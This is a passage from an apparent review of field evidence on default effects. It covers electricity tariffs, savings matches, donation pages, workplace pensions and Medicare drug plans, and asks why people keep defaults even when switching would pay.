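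In Sacramento, by contrast, people's choices had almost nothing to do with what they stood to gain. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the local electricity company offered households new tariffs that charged more at times of high demand. One charged 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on weekdays and about 8 cents at other times for a household's first 700 kilowatt-hours a month. The other charged 75 cents during the same hours, but only on 12 days each summer, announced at least a day ahead. The company randomly chose which households had to sign up for a new tariff and which would move to it unless they objected.

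About 20% signed up when they had to opt in, and more than 95% stayed when the company switched them by default. The default effect was about 76 percentage points, the largest in these field experiments.

Fowlie and colleagues used the previous summer's meter readings to estimate how much each household would gain or lose if it switched tariff without changing its usage. About half would have paid less on the tariff with 12 expensive days. If people weighed the gain against the effort of switching, households with more to gain should have been more likely to join and less likely to leave, but the relationship was close to zero. Of the households that would have lost more than $50 over the whole programme, 21% still took part, about the same share as among all households. Almost half of the households that left the tariff with 12 expensive days after the company moved them to it would have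 saved money by staying.

This seems to support the mental-gap model, but the sums were small. For over 90% of households, the bill would have changed by less than $10 a month on either tariff. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that working out which tariff was cheaper would have been worth $3 to $14 on average over the two years, or $24 to $31 if households also counted the savings from changing their habits. Ignoring the question might therefore have been sensible, and the frictional model accounts for that kind of inattention.

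The Afghan employees knew exactly how large their reward was, because Roshan would add a quarter or a half to their savings. To work out theirs, the Sacramento households would have had to compare a price schedule with their hourly electricity use. The two groups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a reward weakens a default only when people can tell how large the reward is.

### Why people kept the default

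The lottery in Afghanistan removed endorsement as an explanation, because employees had no good reason to see a randomly drawn contribution rate as advice from the company. The staff who introduced the accounts told everyone how the lottery worked. When researchers later asked 816 employees about the matches, 75% believed that chance had determined them, 14% did not and the rest were unsure. Stronger evidence is that only 6 of the 472 employees who could have moved to 5% from another rate did so, although 5% was one of the two defaults. If employees had seen 5% as the company's recommendation, more of those who left 0% would probably have chosen it. Roshan may still have seemed to endorse saving in general by offering the account, but it offered the account to everyone, so this can't explain the difference between the defaults.

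Changing the contribution also took little physical effort, since a phone call was enough. In a survey, 87% of employees said they fully understood how the account worked, and over 70% knew they could change their contribution by phone.

Forgetfulness also does not seem to have been the main problem. About a third of employees changed their contribution during the first few weeks, and almost nobody did after the end of February. The researchers then tried to get the remaining employees to reconsider.

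| What the employee received | Share who then changed their contribution |
|---|---|
| Phone survey about their finances | 3 of 441 (0.7%) |
| Text message giving their current rate and the number to call | 6 of 224 (2.7%) |
| Offer of a financial consultation by phone | 54 of 469 (11.5%) |

In the consultation, employees could ask questions about the account, get help calculating what they would receive at different contribution rates, and change their contribution on the spot. They could skip any part. Of the 295 employees who had a consultation, 95 asked for help with the calculations, and 47 of these changed their contribution. Only 7 of the 200 who didn't ask for this help changed theirs. No other part of the consultation had a clear link to changing contributions.

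Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that many employees stayed with the default because working out how much to save was hard. That would explain why the text messages failed, since reminders help people who already know what they want, and these employees didn't. Present bias would make the problem worse by giving people a reason to put off the calculation.

The evidence for the calculations is weaker than for the consultation as a whole, because the researchers randomly chose who was offered a consultation, but employees decided whether to ask for help. People who already wanted to save more had the most reason to ask what they would get. The consultation was also the only one of the three attempts in which someone offered to make the change immediately. Nearly nine in ten employees who were offered a consultation didn't switch. Present bias also explains only a little of the default effect.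 An employee near the unbiased end of the range was about 9 percentage points less likely to be at the default than one near the most biased end, and differences in this measure accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who stayed.

The enrolment deadline in Sacramento tested for procrastination. Households under opt-in had to join by 1 June 2012, and for weeks beforehand the company sent them letters, hung notices on their doors and phoned them. If households had been putting off the decision, those with the most to gain should have joined by the deadline. But households with more to gain were hardly more likely to join under either tariff. Fowlie and colleagues therefore doubt that procrastination alone explains the result, although it may have played some part.

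When Fowlie and colleagues fitted a model in which households knew how much they would gain, the cost of switching needed to explain the results was far too large for a phone call or an email. A smaller cost is enough if households were guessing. Suppose households would give up $10 to avoid switching, and their guesses about their gain were normally distributed with a mean of $3.53 and a standard deviation of $7.73. About 20% would expect to gain more than $10 and would join, and about 4% would expect to lose more than $10 and would leave, which matches the shares that actually did so.

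The frictional model can reproduce the 76-point effect if it assumes households acted on guesses that had little to do with their real gains. Under that assumption, the model puts no limit on how much they could lose. Households lost little in this case because the company had designed the tariffs to change bills only slightly.

Households might also have stayed because they trusted the company, which had a good reputation with them. Fowlie and colleagues could not rule this out, because the Sacramento experiment had no lottery to keep households from reading the default as advice.

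### What people did after keeping the default

The Sacramento experiment could test whether people who keep a default out of inattention start paying attention later, because the company recorded each household's hourly electricity use for two summers after the offer.

Fowlie and colleagues wanted to compare "active joiners", who would sign up for the new tariff if they had to, with "passive consumers", who would stay on whichever tariff they were given. They couldn't identify individual passive consumers, because a household that stays under opt-out might also have joined under opt-in, but random assignment makes it possible to work out their average response. During peak hours on the 12 expensive days, the opt-out group as a whole cut its use by 0.305 kilowatt-hours per household per hour, and the opt-in group by 0.129. Both groups contained the same proportion of active joiners, so the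 difference of 0.176 must come from the passive consumers, who were on the new tariff only under opt-out. They made up a little over 70% of households, so they cut their use by an average of about 0.24 kilowatt-hours per household per hour.

Active joiners cut theirs by 0.66, or about a quarter of normal use at those times. The passive consumers responded a little over a third as much, although they could have ignored the tariff. The gap narrowed in the second summer, as passive consumers cut their use further and active joiners cut theirs less. People whose bills had jumped in the first year saved much more electricity in the second, presumably because they noticed the higher bills.

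This calculation assumes that active joiners behave the same way whether they sign up or the company enrols them. If signing up makes people more committed, the calculation overstates the difference between the two kinds of household. The comparison is also less reliable for the tariff with high prices every weekday, because the company told people it invited to join that their start might be delayed until 2014.

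People who pay little attention to a choice can still respond to its consequences. Passive consumers may have seen little point in studying an unfamiliar tariff, but once they were on it, they received warnings before the expensive days and could turn down their air conditioning. After the trial, more than 90% of respondents in both groups did not disagree that they wanted to stay on their tariff. However, only 26% of the opt-out group answered that survey, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply.

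The Afghan savers provide evidence that a default can change what people want. After six months, Roshan stopped all the matches and required every employee to say whether they wanted to keep saving. Of the employees who had started at 5%, 50% said yes, compared with 40% of those who had started at 0%. The 5% group was also more likely to say that they could afford to save (71% against 64%), and their balances were still higher long after the experiment. Apparently, some employees learned that they could manage without 5% of their salary after thinking they couldn't.

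Among employees who had neither a match nor a 5% default, only 1% joined when they had to take the initiative, but 34% chose to save when they were asked and had to answer. Assuming that preferences follow a normal curve, the frictional model and the initial participation rates imply that only about 10% of employees without a match would prefer to save. The larger share who said yes may reflect what they had since learned from colleagues, or being asked in person. But we would also expect this if many employees were uncertain about their preferences rather than indifferent, and had no settled view about saving until they had to form one.

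### Two choices on one page

The best comparison between a more important and a less important choice comes from the German fundraising website betterplace.org. In *Defaults and Donations*, Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), some of whom also ran the card game experiment, varied two defaults on the site's donation page. The amount for the charity was initially €10, €20 or €50, or zero, in which case donors had to enter a sum. A separate box suggested adding 5%, 10% or 15% to support the website, which donors could change to another amount or to nothing. The experiment covered 683,910 visits to the page between June 2012 and April 2013, 3.3% of which led to a donation.

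The default affected what individual donors gave. For each of the three default amounts, the most common gift was the default itself, and the share of donors who gave exactly that amount was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than when donors had to enter an amount themselves.

| Default gift | Visits that led to a gift | Extra share of donors giving exactly this sum | Average gift per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
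| None | 3.35% | | €1.69 |
| €10 | 3.39% | 6.4 points | €1.70 |
| €20 | 3.35% | 10.2 points | €1.68 |
| €50 | 3.23% | 6.5 points | €1.77 |

The defaults did not detectably change total giving to the charities. A default of €10 or €20 raised some gifts that would otherwise have been smaller and lowered others that would have been larger. With the €50 default, most of the changes were increases, but slightly fewer visitors gave anything, resulting in about 200 fewer donations. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The published version by Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2019) also reports strong effects on individuals but none on the total.

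The estimated effect on total giving is less precise than the huge sample suggests, because most visitors gave nothing and a few gave a great deal. Based on the 2014 paper's figures, the €50 default could have changed total giving by anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 14%, compared with no default, and a charity would care about a 14% rise. Still, the defaults changed what many donors gave, which someone looking only at the totals could have missed.

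Making an option the default raised the share of donors choosing it by 30 to 40 percentage points for contributions to the website, compared with 5 to 10 points for the charity. For example, about 30% of donors added 15% for the website when that was the default, but fewer than 1% did when the default was 5% or 10%. Higher defaults also raised more money for the website, from 2.9% of the sum donated when the default was 5% to 4.8% when it was 15%, since few people would have added more than the default anyway.

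Because the same people made both choices, differences between experts and novices, or between rich and poor, can't explain the gap. Donors had come to the page to give to a charity, and a typical gift was €20, while the median contribution to the website was 25 cents. The result supports the popular claim but doesn't show which part of it is correct. The contribution to the website involved less money, and donors had probably thought about it less and were less sure how much was appropriate. Donors also typed the gift into a box but picked the contribution from a short list of percentages, which may have made the default look more like the normal choice.

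Between 43% and 46% of donors removed the suggested contribution to the website altogether, although most would have paid only a euro or two. Some donors were more likely than others to keep defaults in general. Among those who gave the suggested sum to the charity, 55% also kept the suggested contribution to the website, compared with 37% of the rest.

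## Workplace pension records: who leaves the default, and when

Pension plans record every contribution, so researchers can track for years whether people keep or leave a default, among far more people than any experiment could enrol. The records show how much each employee paid in, which funds received the money and when either changed, and they usually include age and pay. But they don't show what the employee wanted or knew, so researchers can't distinguish someone who is content with the default from someone who never opened the letter about it.

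Most of these records come from American 401(k) plans, workplace pensions in which employees invest part of their pay and the employer often adds a matching contribution.

### A company that changed its default

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its pension plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join the plan had to fill in a form or phone the administrator, pick a contribution rate of up to 15% of pay and divide the money among nine funds. From that date, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3% of pay, all of it invested in a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. They could change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan, at any time.

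Of the employees hired after the default changed, 86% were in the plan 3 to 15 months after being hired. Only 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined by the same point in their employment, so the default effect was 49 percentage points. The two groups were not randomly assigned, but they were similar, and the company kept the same funds and the same match.

The default also influenced how people saved. Among new employees, 61% contributed exactly the default 3% of pay, all to the default money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had chosen that combination. The average contribution among members fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay. If non-members count as saving nothing, the average rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8%.

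The average rose so little partly because the default reduced some people's saving. Under opt-in, about 33 in every 100 recent recruits had joined at a rate other than 3%. Madrian and Shea calculate that, even if everyone the default brought into the plan stayed at 3%, a further 12 in every 100 employees were contributing 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate. So more than a third of the people who would have joined at another rate kept the default. These people evidently cared about saving. But a person can firmly want to save without having a view on whether to save 3% or 6%, and the old form made people pick a rate.

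Some employees seem to have taken the default as advice. People hired before April 1998 were never enrolled automatically and had to choose a fund themselves. Among them, those who joined the plan after automatic enrollment began for new hires were much more likely to choose the money market fund, the new default, than those who had joined earlier. Madrian and Shea think the most likely reason is that they saw the default as the company's recommendation. Late joiners may also have been more cautious or less confident investors than colleagues who had signed up promptly.

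### Quick exits and slow ones

About 15% of new employees opted out of the plan, nearly all of them in their first month, and membership then stayed at around 85%. Members were much slower to leave the default contribution rate or fund. At first, 92% had both, and 57% still did after 15 months.

Opting out is a fairly simple decision, because the employee only has to compare having the money now with saving it at 3%. Choosing a better rate and fund is harder, because the employee has to work out what they are. If people who needed the cash knew it, while people who stayed were unsure how to save, this pattern is what the popular claim predicts, since it holds that defaults matter most when preferences are weak or payoffs are unclear.

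The company's match allows a rough test of whether higher stakes lead people to leave the default. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar she contributed, up to 6% of pay. An employee who stayed at the default of 3% received a match worth 1.5% of her pay and could have received 3% by doubling her contribution. On a salary of $30,000, the difference is $450 a year. Under the frictional model, many employees should have left the default around their first anniversary. Instead, the share who had left rose at a fairly steady rate from the first month, as the mental-gap model predicts. However, some employees may have raised their contributions early in anticipation of the match, and the records cover no one for much more than three months after it began.

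### A default that suited almost nobody

If defaults work best on people with weak preferences, people should quickly leave a default that is far from what they want. *The Limitations of Defaults* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2010) reports that at three companies with default contributions of 2% or 3% of pay, 51% to 61% of employees were still at that rate after a year. It also covers a British firm that enrolled new employees at 12% of pay.

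The British default was a poor choice because the firm added nothing to an employee's contributions on the first 12% of pay and matched the next 6% pound for pound. Suppose an employee wants to save 12% of her pay on average. If she contributes 12% every year, she never receives a match. If she contributes 6% one year and 18% the next, she saves the same amount of her own money and gets an extra 6% of a year's pay from the firm, about £1,700 on the median salary of £28,700.

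Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied 671 of the firm's employees. After 3 months, 35% had never left the default rate, and after 12 months, 25%. The true figures are probably lower, because the study excluded anyone who quit the plan in the first year. Most of those who left the default moved to a rate well away from 12%. After a year, 31% of all employees were at 4%, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed, and 10% were at 18%, the rate that earned the full match.

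People left this default faster than they usually leave a 3% one, which supports the claim that defaults matter most when preferences are weak. The firm's employees may have been unusually attentive to money, so the evidence would be better if the firm had also hired some people under a different default. But the same employees were much less likely to change the default investment, a mixture of bonds and shares.

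| After 12 months | Kept the default investment | Changed the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the 12% rate | 18% | 7% |
| Changed the rate | 48% | 27% |

Nearly half of the employees changed the contribution rate but kept the default investment. Inattention can't easily explain this, because they had dealt with the plan when they changed the rate. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it, so they trusted the firm's choice. If so, this is evidence that defaults have more effect when payoffs are unclear. However, the default investment, unlike the default rate, may also have been close to what many of them wanted.

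A quarter of the employees stayed at 12% for a year and received no match. Most of those who left the default did so early. Between the third month and the twelfth, less than 4% of the remaining employees left it each month. Those who stayed probably included some who found the decision especially hard and some who hadn't thought about it.

In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) compared 159,216 American workers hired before and after 86 firms raised a default contribution rate that was already above zero. For each extra percentage point in the default, the share of workers in the plan fell by nearly 1 point, and the share who contributed something, but less than the old default, rose by about 1 point.

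Raising the default contribution from 3% to 6% moved about 6 in every hundred workers below 3%, a small effect but in the direction the frictional model predicts. A worker who ideally wants to save 1% may tolerate a default of 3% but find it worth switching to 1% when the default is 6%. The endowment channel implies that people judge every rate by whether it gives them more or less take-home pay than the default. In that case, the higher default should have made low contributions less common, because a contribution of 4% feels like a loss when the default is 3% but not when it is 6%.

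### Why low-paid employees stay longer

At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, 74% of new employees earning less than $20,000 a year had the exact default, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Younger employees and women were also more likely to keep it. Membership ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups under opt-in, and from 80% to 95% under automatic enrolment. If the lowest-paid group had the lowest membership and the highest-paid group the highest in both cases, the default effect would be 67 percentage points for the lowest-paid and 27 for the highest-paid. The effect would also be larger for the lowest-paid in logits (3.3 compared with 2.2), so the difference wouldn't only be due to the highest-paid having less room to rise.

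Low pay could have this effect for several reasons, one being that the default might suit low-paid people better. At the American company, low-paid employees who joined voluntarily contributed less than high-paid ones, so a 3% default was probably closer to what low-paid employees wanted.

The British firm makes that explanation less convincing, because its default contribution rate was very high, at 12%. Low-paid employees who left the default moved an average of 6.9 percentage points away from it, compared with 6.0 for better-paid employees. Yet low-paid employees were more likely to keep the default, and employees at 12% earned about a third less than their colleagues' contributions and pay would predict. Beshears and colleagues prove that, if nobody's ideal rate is exactly 12%, these figures are inconsistent with a rule under which everyone's chance of leaving depends only on how far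 their ideal rate is from 12%.

The proof is by contradiction. For any distance from 12%, a larger share of the better paid than of the lower paid had moved to a rate within that distance. Under the common rule, a larger share of the better paid must then also have had their ideal rate within that distance. But everyone's ideal rate lies within the greatest possible distance, so both shares must be 100% at that distance, and the better paid cannot have the larger share.

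Beshears and colleagues think that low-paid employees face higher barriers to making a decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial knowledge. They acknowledge that better-paid employees may also have had more reason to leave the default, since they could more easily afford the 18% contribution that earned the full match. At any firm, low-paid employees could also be more likely to stay in the default because they have less money to gain by leaving. At the American company, moving from 3% to 6% would have increased the match by $300 a year for someone earning $20,000 and by $1,125 for someone earning $75,000. If both found the change equally troublesome, the better-paid employee would be more likely to make it, even if the two were equally knowledgeable and attentive.

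Goda, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-In and Auto-Enrollment?*, found that financial literacy was an important predictor of who made active saving choices under opt-in. Under automatic enrolment, present bias was the most important behavioural predictor of contributions. They conclude that, if these relationships are causal, automatic enrolment increases saving mainly among people with low financial literacy. This is consistent with the experiments by Mrkva and colleagues, in which knowledge accounted for nearly all the difference between richer and poorer people.

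### Catching up later

Many studies of pension defaults stop after a year or so, when the effect is near its largest. In the 13 field studies that Beshears and colleagues reviewed, automatic enrolment raised membership by 26 to 91 percentage points within the first year, but by only 12 to 36 points after two to five years. Under the 3% default at the company Madrian and Shea studied, the increase in average contributions fell from 1.1% of pay in the early months to 0.5% after 26 months.

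Choukhmane compared workers hired in the year before and the year after 34 American firms introduced automatic enrolment at 3%. After a year, the median automatically enrolled worker had contributed 3% of a year's salary in total, compared with nothing for the median worker under opt-in. After three years, the two medians were about the same, because many workers under opt-in had joined and chosen higher rates. But the gap remained among the workers who saved least, so automatic enrolment had a lasting effect on people who would otherwise have saved very little.

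The firms matched half of contributions up to 6% of pay, so a worker who spent a year outside the plan appeared to be giving up a lot of employer money. Researchers who assumed this money was lost for good concluded that people must find changing their pension extremely unpleasant. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) considered several possible reasons for staying with the default, including opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. Choukhmane reports that they put the average cost of opting out at around $2,000.

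A worker who contributes nothing in her first year and 6% in her second gets the same total match as one who contributes 3% in both. If she expects to make up for the delay, waiting costs her little. Choukhmane fitted a model of lifetime saving that allowed for this and found that a cost of about $250 per change in contribution rate was enough to explain the records.

The frictional model therefore fits much better than the first-year figures suggest. For many workers the stakes of a year's delay are modest, so pension defaults are weaker evidence than they might seem that people stay put even when the stakes are very high. The model assumes, though, that everyone faces the same cost, which covers everything from filling in forms to working out how much to save. A few very inattentive people and many mildly reluctant ones could produce the same average delay. The version published in the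 *American Economic Review* in 2025 draws on more than 100 American plans and keeps the $250 estimate. It reports modest average gains after three years and a significant reduction in the inequality of savings.

Automatic enrolment in one job can also reduce saving in the next. Britain began requiring employers to enrol workers automatically in 2012, starting with the largest, so for some years people could move from a firm that enrolled them to one that didn't have to. Among 107,795 people who changed jobs, those whose previous employer was already subject to the requirement were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than those whose previous employer was not. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the true effect could be very small. Choukhmane thinks people saved less because they had already built up some pension, but he notes that they might instead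 have expected the new employer to enrol them too. In that case, the first default would have made them less attentive.

### Changing jobs and refusing increases

People also lose much of what they saved through a default when they leave their employer. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A calculation based on the first year alone, as in the early studies, suggests that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The figure fell to 0.6% once Choi and colleagues allowed for what happened later.

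Part of the difference comes from the catching up that Choukhmane describes. Between 43% and 90% of the employees at each firm left within five years, many of them before they had the right to keep their employer's matching contributions. Those who left took out 42% of their pension money in cash. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it and send a cheque unless the employee gave other instructions. This default could undo the saving that the default at the start of the job had produced.

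Among people with accounts of the same size, those under the automatic policies cashed out about as often as the others. This suggests that people with little wish to save were not quicker to cash out what the default had saved for them. The policies increased withdrawals mainly by creating more small accounts.

Automatic increases in contribution rates show that a default can weaken when it changes. In a group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but for nearly all its firms the data captured only opt-outs made before the first increase was due. In plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, about 63% accepted the first increase. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their 21-firm sample were more aware of each date. If they are right, many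 people had kept the earlier rate because nothing had prompted them to think about it.

In Britain, by contrast, opt-outs did not rise significantly when the minimum default contribution went from 2% to 5% and then to 8% of income. Choi and colleagues point out that the employer's contribution, which employees forfeit by opting out, rose from 1% to 3% over the same period. Opting out therefore became more expensive even as saving became more of a burden.

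The 0.6% estimate comes from only nine firms, and it assumes that people who leave join an employer with an identical plan and behave the same way there. State programmes for workers without a pension at work seem to have done better. *Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (2025) uses tax records from Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland and Oregon, which require employers without a pension plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts. Enrolment raised saving by 1.35 percentage points of pay, from a base of less than 1%, and withdrawals rose by much less. Low-paid workers gained most, and people who moved to a firm outside the programme kept the extra money they had built up. Without the default, these workers would probably have done less catching up later, because they had been saving so little.

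### Who notices

Pension records can reveal something about attention if they also cover people's other savings. If someone already saves as much as she wants and her pension contributions rise automatically, she can save less elsewhere, provided she notices. Raj Chetty and colleagues used Danish records this way in a 2014 study. They classed about 15% of people as active savers, who responded to tax incentives mainly by moving money between accounts. The other 85% or so were passive savers, who ignored the incentives but saved more when contributions rose automatically.

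Choi and colleagues report another estimate from that work, that people offset about 30% of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. This is not a default effect, because nobody can opt out of a compulsory contribution, but it suggests that most people didn't adjust to a change they might not have chosen. Not all of them were inattentive, since people with no other savings and little access to credit have nothing to adjust. Others may have been glad of the extra saving.

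Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, come closer to measuring attention directly by linking German pension records to a survey. They examine the automatic enrolment of low-income employees in the public pension system, where employees chose only whether to be in or out. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most people opted out. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues attribute the fairly small effect partly to the simplicity of the choice and the ease of leaving.

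Among the German employees, the default effect was larger where the incentive to enrol was higher, whereas in the Afghan savings experiment a generous match weakened it. An inverted U, in which defaults matter most when people are close to indifferent, can account for both results. Most of the German employees preferred not to enrol, so a better incentive brought more of them close to indifference. The Afghan match moved many employees past indifference, so that they preferred to save.

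The German default also had a stronger effect on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. They can hardly have weighed up the pension and decided to keep it. But their ignorance may result from a weak preference, because people who don't much care about a small pension have little reason to find out whether they have one.

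## Medicare drug plans: what happens when switching is worth a great deal

A poor pension default may cost people less than it first appears to, because those who start saving late can catch up. But a patient whose insurance stops covering her medicine finds out at the pharmacy, and she can't make up the missed tablets next year. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied older Americans on low incomes whom the government had randomly assigned to drug-insurance plans. Some plans covered most of a person's medicines and others covered few, so the researchers could test whether people with more to gain from leaving a default are more likely to leave it.

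### The plan lottery

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and its Part D covers prescription drugs. Private insurers sell Part D plans in 34 regions, and in 2016 the average person could choose from 26 plans. About 30% of people in Medicare receive a subsidy because their incomes are low. The study covers those who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, and so get the most generous subsidy.

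People with the low-income subsidy can choose from several free plans in their region. In any plan, they pay the same small amount for each covered prescription ($1.30 for a generic drug and $3.90 for a branded one in 2020). For them, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. Every plan must cover at least two drugs in each of 148 classes, but insurers can choose which ones. In 2009, three of the nine free plans in New York didn't cover the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A Lipitor user in one of those plans could pay the full price, take a different drug or change plans. During the study period, people with the subsidy could change plans in any month.

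The default is a plan that the government picks at random from the free ones. It does this when a person joins Medicare at 65, when a plan raises its premium above the subsidy and so stops being free, and when a plan closes. After a premium increase, it moves only the people it had assigned to the plan, since those who chose the plan themselves may be willing to pay for it. Each time, the person gets a letter and can choose a different plan.

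Only 16% of new members chose a plan before their cover began. The other 84% took the plan they had drawn, and after five years only 45% of members had ever chosen one. Some presumably drew the plan they would have picked anyway, but 92% of people had at least five free plans, so this should have happened to no more than about one in five. That leaves at least 35% who spent five years in a plan that wasn't their first choice. For some, the difference may have been trivial, because a person who takes one common drug might do equally well in any plan.

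In New York and Texas, the researchers could see which drugs new members had taken before they turned 65. People whose plan covered few of their drugs were not consistently more likely to choose another plan than people whose plan covered most of theirs. Even among the sickest, no more than half made a choice within five years.

### A default that moves people

In most insurance markets the default is to stay in last year's plan, so it is hard to tell whether people stay because of the default or because changing plans is a nuisance. The premium rule separates these two explanations. Insurers submit their premiums before the government sets the subsidy, which is an average of the premiums in the region, so they can't be sure whether their own premium will be above or below it. Of the plans that were free in 2008, 44% were not free in 2009. People in plans priced just above the subsidy should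 therefore be much like people in plans priced just below it, except that the default moves only the first group to a new plan.

Fewer than 1% of people whose plan fell just below the line changed plans at the turn of the year, compared with about 97% of those whose plan fell just above it. The government's reassignment accounted for nearly all of the difference, and only about 2% of people chose a new plan themselves.

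This is close to the test that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl proposed. The result counts against the idea that people had stayed in the old plan to avoid the disruption of switching. They could have kept it for a few dollars a month, but hardly anyone did, and only 0.5% of those who were moved went back within the year.

Some people may have refused to pay any premium, however small. The researchers checked this with people who had picked the same plans themselves and would stay in them by default even when the plans stopped being free. Their switching rate rose by about 20 percentage points at that point. If the two groups are equally sensitive to price, the premium explains at most a quarter of the 96-point effect.

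The move also reduced people's drug spending over the following year by 6.4%, or about $213 from an average of $3,329, compared with people whose plan had stayed free. This spending includes what Medicare, Medicaid and the insurer paid, so it measures the medicine people received, not what they paid themselves. The fall was larger for drugs people take long-term (7.8%) than for others (2.8%), and it lasted at least two years.

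How much patients lost depends on how good the substitutes were. If each drug has the same price in all plans, the fall is 5.0%. If all the drugs in a class are equally good, so that patients lose nothing by switching from an expensive one to a cheap one, it is 2.1%. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues regard 2.1% as a minimum, because some cheap drugs, such as the older antipsychotics, are less effective than newer ones in the same class. Spending on other medical care didn't clearly change, so there is no direct evidence that the moves harmed anyone's health.

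### Good and bad draws

The central test uses the people who were moved when their plan stopped being free. For each person, the researchers ranked the free plans by the share of her existing prescriptions they covered, then divided the ranking into fifths. Because the government assigned new plans at random, everyone had the same chance of getting a plan from each fifth.

People who were randomly assigned a plan from the worst fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6%, about three times the 4.3% cut among the others who were moved, but they were only 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an active choice. The table compares each fifth with people whose plans had stayed free, about 1% of whom switched on their own. The last two columns cover the tenth of people for whom the free plans differed most.

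| How well the new plan fitted | Fall in drug spending, everyone | Extra share who chose, everyone | Fall in drug spending, most at stake | Extra share who chose, most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 13.2% | 7.3 points | 30.0% | 7.6 points |
| Second worst | 8.2% | 6.3 points | 13.1% | 5.3 points |
| Middle | 6.3% | 5.4 points | 8.5% | 4.3 points |
| Second best | 5.5% | 5.1 points | 14.0% | 4.4 points |
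| Best fifth | 2.5% | 5.0 points | no clear change | 3.4 points |

Being assigned one of the worst-fitting plans instead of one of the best raised the share of people who chose a plan themselves by 2.3 percentage points overall, and by 4.2 points among those with the most at stake. In that second group, people assigned the worst-fitting plans were more than twice as likely to choose as those assigned the best. Still, more than nine in ten of those with the worst fit kept a plan that reduced their drug spending by nearly a third.

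It may be that about 92% of people never noticed they had a choice, and that the few who did weighed it much as the frictional model assumes. The records can't confirm this because they don't include who read the letter. Experience didn't seem to help either. Among people with the worst-fitting plans, the extra share who had made a choice rose from 5.5 points in the first three months to 6.2 points by the end of the year, although by then most had presumably tried to fill a prescription that the plan didn't cover.

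### How large the cost of choosing would have to be

In the frictional model, people keep a bad default only when the burden of choosing outweighs what they would gain. Among people with the most at stake, those in the worst-fitting plans lost about $1,112 worth of drugs a year. Returning to their old plan would have cost them at most $72 in premiums. If they valued the drugs at full price, the model implies that each of the 92.4% who stayed would have given up more than $1,040 to avoid choosing.

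At the other end, 3.4% of people left even a plan that fitted them well. They had almost nothing to gain, so their switching cost must have been close to zero. That leaves only 4.2% of people with a cost between zero and $1,040.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues think such a lopsided pattern is implausible, and a rough calculation shows why. If the value people placed on avoiding the choice followed a bell curve that matched those two shares, it would average about $4,800. That is more than the whole year's drugs were worth, and about 19 times the $250 that Choukhmane found sufficient to explain pension records. Yet this choice looks easier than the pension one, because the subsidy removes most of the arithmetic about deductibles and charges, and people who wanted their old cover back already knew the plan and didn't need to search.

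This argument is weakest on the value of the drugs, because patients who pay a dollar or two for a prescription may take medicines they would never buy at full price. If all the drugs in a class are interchangeable, the loss in the worst-fitting plans falls from 30% to about 10%, or roughly $350 a year. The minimum cost of choosing would then be under $300, which isn't absurd. But the cost would still have to be higher than that for more than nine people in ten, and close to zero for a few.

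### People who choose once and then stop

The frictional model could still hold if nearly everyone's cost of choosing exceeded any loss in the data. In that case, only the 4% or so with intermediate costs should choose at some times and not at others.

The researchers tested this with 84 plans that closed, which had 32,852 subsidised members. Some members had originally chosen their plan and others had been randomly assigned to it, but all of them faced a new random default when it closed. The researchers could therefore observe two decisions for each person.

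| | Chose a new plan when the old one closed | Took the random default |
|---|---|---|
| Had picked the old plan | 7% | 21% |
| Had been placed in the old plan | 6% | 66% |

About 26.5% of people chose a plan on one occasion but not the other, six times as many as the model predicts. Only a quarter of those who had picked their old plan picked one again, so most people who had shown they could choose a plan accepted a random one the next time.

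People who had picked before were over three times as likely to pick again as people who hadn't (25.6% against 7.7%), so choosing wasn't completely random. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's attention is the sum of a lasting trait and a passing shock. The trait accounted for about a third of the variation and the shocks for the rest. Age, sex, race and state of health together explained only about 3%, so officials couldn't use them to predict who will ignore the next letter.

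There are only two decisions per person, and the 4% prediction comes from a different group, all of whom had been placed in their previous plan. The prediction also assumes that choosing stays equally hard for each person, but someone exhausted or ill one autumn might find it much harder than she did two years earlier. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule this out. But for this to explain the results, people would have to be so tired, so often, that they ignore hundreds of dollars' worth of lost medicine, which would be very hard to distinguish from attention that comes and goes by chance.

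### Did people know what they were losing?

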